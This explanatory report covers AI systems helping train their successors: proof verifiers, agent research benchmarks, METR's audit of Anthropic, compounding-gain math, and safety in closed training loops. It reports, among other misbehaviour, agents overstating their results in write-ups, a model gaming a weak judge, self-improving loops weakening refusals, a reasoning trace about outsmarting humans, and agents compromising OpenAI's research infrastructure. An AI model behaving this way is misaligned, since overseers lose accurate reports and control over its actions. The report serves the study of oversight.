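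One famous proof also adds little to a training set. The 130 billion tokens that the agents wrote on Navier–Stokes are less than 1% of the text DeepSeek used for pretraining, and most of them are presumably dead ends. AlphaProof, by comparison, learned from millions of problems of varying difficulty. If solutions to open problems improve later models, the hundreds of lesser results may matter more than the famous ones.

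Open problems can serve as training tasks because Lean can check a proof even when nobody knew the answer beforehand. The model still needs some successes to learn from, and it can get its first ones by practicing on easier variants of a problem, as AlphaProof did.

This approach depends on a sound verifier, which helps to explain why the clearest cases come from mathematics and theoretical computer science. Reddy M and Karmakar derive the cost of an unsound one in a simple model, where true quality and the verifier's rating both follow bell curves with correlation ρ. The expected true quality of the top-rated candidate among N is

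ρ × E[max of N ratings]

so with ρ = 0.5 a search gains half as much as it would with a perfect verifier. In practice the loss can be larger. In one of their tests on computer programs, a verifier with a measured correlation of about 0.5 delivered only 32% of the possible gain from 4,096 candidates.

### Teaching superhuman reasoning to people

If people can learn from a machine's reasoning, the reasoning contains more than a record of one lucky search. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many say it has solved chess and Go. Players of those games have been able to study superhuman programs for years, so their experience is the best evidence of what people can learn from machines.

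In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 with the moves a modern Go program would have chosen. The quality of human play improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and the quality of those moves improved. The timing suggests that players learned from the programs, although a historical comparison cannot rule out every other cause.

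In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether AlphaZero's chess ideas could be taught. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to ideas rarely found in human games. To select ideas that could be taught, they trained a weaker network on example positions for each idea and kept the ideas it learned to apply to new positions. The method tests whether superhuman reasoning can improve both people and another model.

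Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the selected ideas, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves, and attempted new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions. Four players are too few to show how much others would benefit from this training, or whether it would help them win games.

Mathematicians are at an earlier stage with the Riemann proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares it to Move 37, an AlphaGo move that surprised professional players in 2016. They could see the whole board and study how the game continued, but nobody can yet explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end.

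## What people still supply, and what forecasters conclude

The Riemann proof still needed people to choose the problem, steer the search and check the code. Training loops depend on people in much the same way, for goals, environments, expert-written tasks, verifiers, new training methods and audits. Models have taken over much of the bulk work in three of these:

| What people supply | How far models have taken over | What people still did |
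|---|---|---|
| Expert-written tasks | A Gemini model turned about a million problems into 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof | Translated the first 2,500 problems by hand |
| Environments | Explorer-Zero's self-made AppWorld tasks trained an agent almost as well as the human tasks did | Built AppWorld itself |
| Verifiers | DeepSeek's proof verifier needed no human labels in its last two rounds of training | Graded the first proofs |

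In each case a model expanded something that people had started. None of these systems reaches the top level of Yang and colleagues' five-level scale, where tasks, rewards and environments all adapt together. Setting goals, devising new training methods and auditing are harder to automate, and most of the evidence about them comes from inside the leading laboratories.

### Goals and research tasks

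Those laboratories now use their models to help build the next ones. If a model did all of this work without people, and each new model did it better, that would be full recursive self-improvement.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' research output.

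Anthropic describes a smaller human role. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts and that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. The two companies may be counting different things. If every decision counts equally, choosing which bug to fix next affects the percentage as much as choosing to train a new model.

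OpenAI has also estimated how often its agents complete the tasks that researchers give them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the November figures:

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed. The average also combines kinds of work with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports 79% success at monitoring training runs but a 75% failure rate on complex code for running models. An AI with these results could still serve as a research intern, because an intern can ask for help. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour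 tasks needed at least one human intervention.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgment. They said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding tool Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

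### New training methods

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models can invent a training method without help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The test used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked models that had never seen the paper on this method to find something equally good, and let them run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

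GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent one. The test covers only one method, though it is a method for the kind of loop that would have to improve itself.

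In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the broader task of working on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both resulting papers. A second model running in different software failed in the same ways. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs, which helps guard against hindsight.

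Agents do much better when they have a number to improve. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, describes an agent that spent about two days on the training code for a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. The researcher Andrej Karpathy confirmed that the changes were real and that he had not found them himself.

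The same post describes a public competition to train such a model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, competitors have set 77 records, cutting the time from 45 to 1.4 minutes, and only four recent improvements are credited to AI systems. So far, then, agents seem better at applying and tuning known methods than at inventing new ones.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of this measures how much faster a laboratory's models improve as a result. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried to find out at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the estimates, all of which compare recent progress on benchmarks or similar well-specified tasks with an earlier period:

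| Basis of the estimate | Recent speed relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of many benchmarks, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). But a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run, and the experiment may fail. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, starts from the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic staff merged each day and infers that their effective output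 more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with this calculation.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic has an index of the share of research that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If that 26% took no time and people did everything else at their old speed, the work would go only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times faster. So if both figures are roughly right, much of the speedup must come from AI helping with tasks that people lead. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup.

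METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up their own AI R&D. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

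METR found that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

### Why a working loop need not accelerate

Suppose the first round of a loop improves a model by 10 points on some scale, and each later round gains r times as much as the round before. After n rounds the total gain is

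10 × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1))

which approaches 10/(1 − r) if r is below 1.

| Ratio r | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 17 | 21.9 | 27.7 | 32.4 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 10 | 21 | 33.1 | 61.1 | 159.4 | no limit, and speeding up |

With r = 0.7, every round produces a better model, but the total gain never passes 33.3 points. The model could still end up far beyond human level. If the best people were 20 points above the starting model, it would overtake them in the third round and then level off.

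How long each round takes also matters. Suppose the first round takes ten months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. With r = 0.7, the model gains 1 point a month in the first round, 1.4 in the second and almost 2 in the third. Monthly progress speeds up, yet the total gain stops just short of 33.3 points after about 20 months. A year or two of faster progress is therefore weak evidence that r is above 1.

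### Evidence on the ratio

Small experiments suggest that each round of training gains less than the one before, a ratio below 1. In Cai and colleagues' three rounds, the number of problems that Qwen3-8B could not solve fell by 17, then 13, then 10, so each gain was about 0.77 times the previous one. If that continued, the model would eventually solve about 73 of the 88 problems it had failed at first. Qwen3-8B did the best of the three models by this count. R-Zero generated new problems in every round and still got worse after the third.

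In those experiments, though, the training method stayed the same. In a laboratory, people and agents keep changing it, which could raise the ratio.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures since 2023. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Each line represents a constant rate of progress, so on this reading the invention of reasoning models raised the speed of progress once, without making it compound. Several other curves also fitted individual measures well, so the shape of the trend remains uncertain.

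The ratio also depends on the scale used. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans, and tracks the task length at which models succeed half the time. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Each gain is twice the last when measured in hours, but all the gains are the same size when measured in doublings. Nobody knows which measure better reflects a model's ability to improve its successor.

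METR's estimate for Anthropic does not give the ratio either, because it compares two periods in which the company's staff and computing power also changed. The ratio measures what better models would add if everything else stayed the same. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup. It also found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back, which is evidence against an early leveling off.

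In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If his measure corresponds to r, then r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and all later rounds together add only 11% to 25% to the first gain. Naam argues that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration, but METR's assessment has since weakened that point. He still expects very rapid progress, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

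### Forecasts of fast progress

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, relies on iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model uses extra computation to find answers and the next model learns to give them with less. Its key assumption is that by 2027 models can judge both mathematics and subjective work well, so the cycle improves them at many other tasks. In the scenario, AI systems become superhuman programmers, then superhuman AI researchers, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027.

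AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, where checking is exact. The evidence is much less favorable for subjective work, where a model trained with a weak judge learned to earn credit that better judges denied. The scenario does allow for bottlenecks, since its many superhuman programmers at first make algorithmic progress only about four times faster.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. This target is worth taking seriously because the company met its target for the research intern on time and its agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. But the agents studied by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues did badly at moving from well-defined tasks to choosing the right ones. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement.

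Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated distillation and amplification, is now among the most worried. Forbes Australia reported that in November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His concern is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading, which is reward hacking on a much larger scale. His warning does not depend on r being above 1, since a model could be dangerous well before its progress levels off.

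### Reasons to expect slower progress

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, lists three requirements for a runaway loop: models keep producing better models, each generation brings a bigger gain than the last, and friction does not cancel out the gains. He agrees that models are becoming central to AI development but thinks friction will make progress closer to linear than exponential.

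Lambert's main example is that agents are good at improving one number, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the model's other abilities must not be damaged. The 700-change experiment fits his example, since the agent had a single number to improve. Lambert wrote in March 2026, before OpenAI's agents had doubled their success rate, but his objection is more about which tasks matter than how many tasks agents finish.

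In September, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked three researchers why the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, records a different bottleneck from each:

- Beren Millidge of Zyphra suggested that models might master everything that people turn into a benchmark or training environment, but generalize poorly beyond it. He thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent.
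- John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to whatever models do worst, such as exercising judgment or checking their own work. A model that writes far more code than a person does not make its user 100 times more productive.
- Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said it depends on how far the current recipe, a transformer network plus reinforcement learning, is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

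To illustrate Schulman's point, if checking results takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes only five times faster. Better verifiers would raise that limit, so the forecasts depend heavily on progress in open-ended judgment. It is harder to test O'Neill's question of whether a million automated researchers would find a better recipe or refine the current one until little is left to gain.

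### Safety training in closed loops

A loop can keep improving a model's reasoning while undoing other training. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, for example, but a loop that rewards only correct programs contains no such requests. If an update weakens the refusals, nothing in the reward restores them.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found this kind of damage in several self-improving systems. Models trained on data they had generated, including some trained with Absolute Zero, handled harmful requests less safely than before. An agent with fixed weights could also become less safe by accumulating memories of its past work. Zhao and colleagues had noticed a warning sign in Absolute Zero itself, when a Llama model wrote in a reasoning trace about outsmarting "less intelligent humans". Nobody had trained the model to write this, although a single trace proves little.

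*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that no group of AI agents can keep evolving without outside information and remain as safe as it was at the start. The reasoning resembles the data-processing inequality. A closed loop cannot gain information about what people value, and each round of sampling can lose some, starting with rare cases. The paper's experiments on two closed systems fit this prediction, but the theory does not establish how fast the loss would happen in practice.

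The loss may be small when people still choose the problems. Ye and colleagues compared two models and found that the one trained with verifiable rewards did almost as well on safety questions as the ordinary one. But those questions mostly test knowledge about safety, and a model can answer them correctly and still comply with a harmful request. Developers could add human-written safety examples to every round and test the model's behavior after each one. Both measures would bring in outside information, so the loop would no longer be closed.

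### Human goals and independent audits

People have a reason to keep setting goals and checking results even where a model could do the work, because a loop that chose its own goals and graded itself against them could drift far from what people intended while all its scores rose. Agents also cause problems during the research itself. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

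Outside auditors can catch what an AI company's own reports leave out. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that those risks were very low. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the speedup exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

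This kind of audit depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions. Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to what its internal risk teams have, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

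Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown in this research and mandatory safety rules. Limiting a single model may just move the work to other models. When OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model in August, the computing power for that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

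Pachocki has since proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A laboratory would cross each limit only after reaching a certain milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would therefore let a laboratory keep training the same base model on the model's own reasoning.
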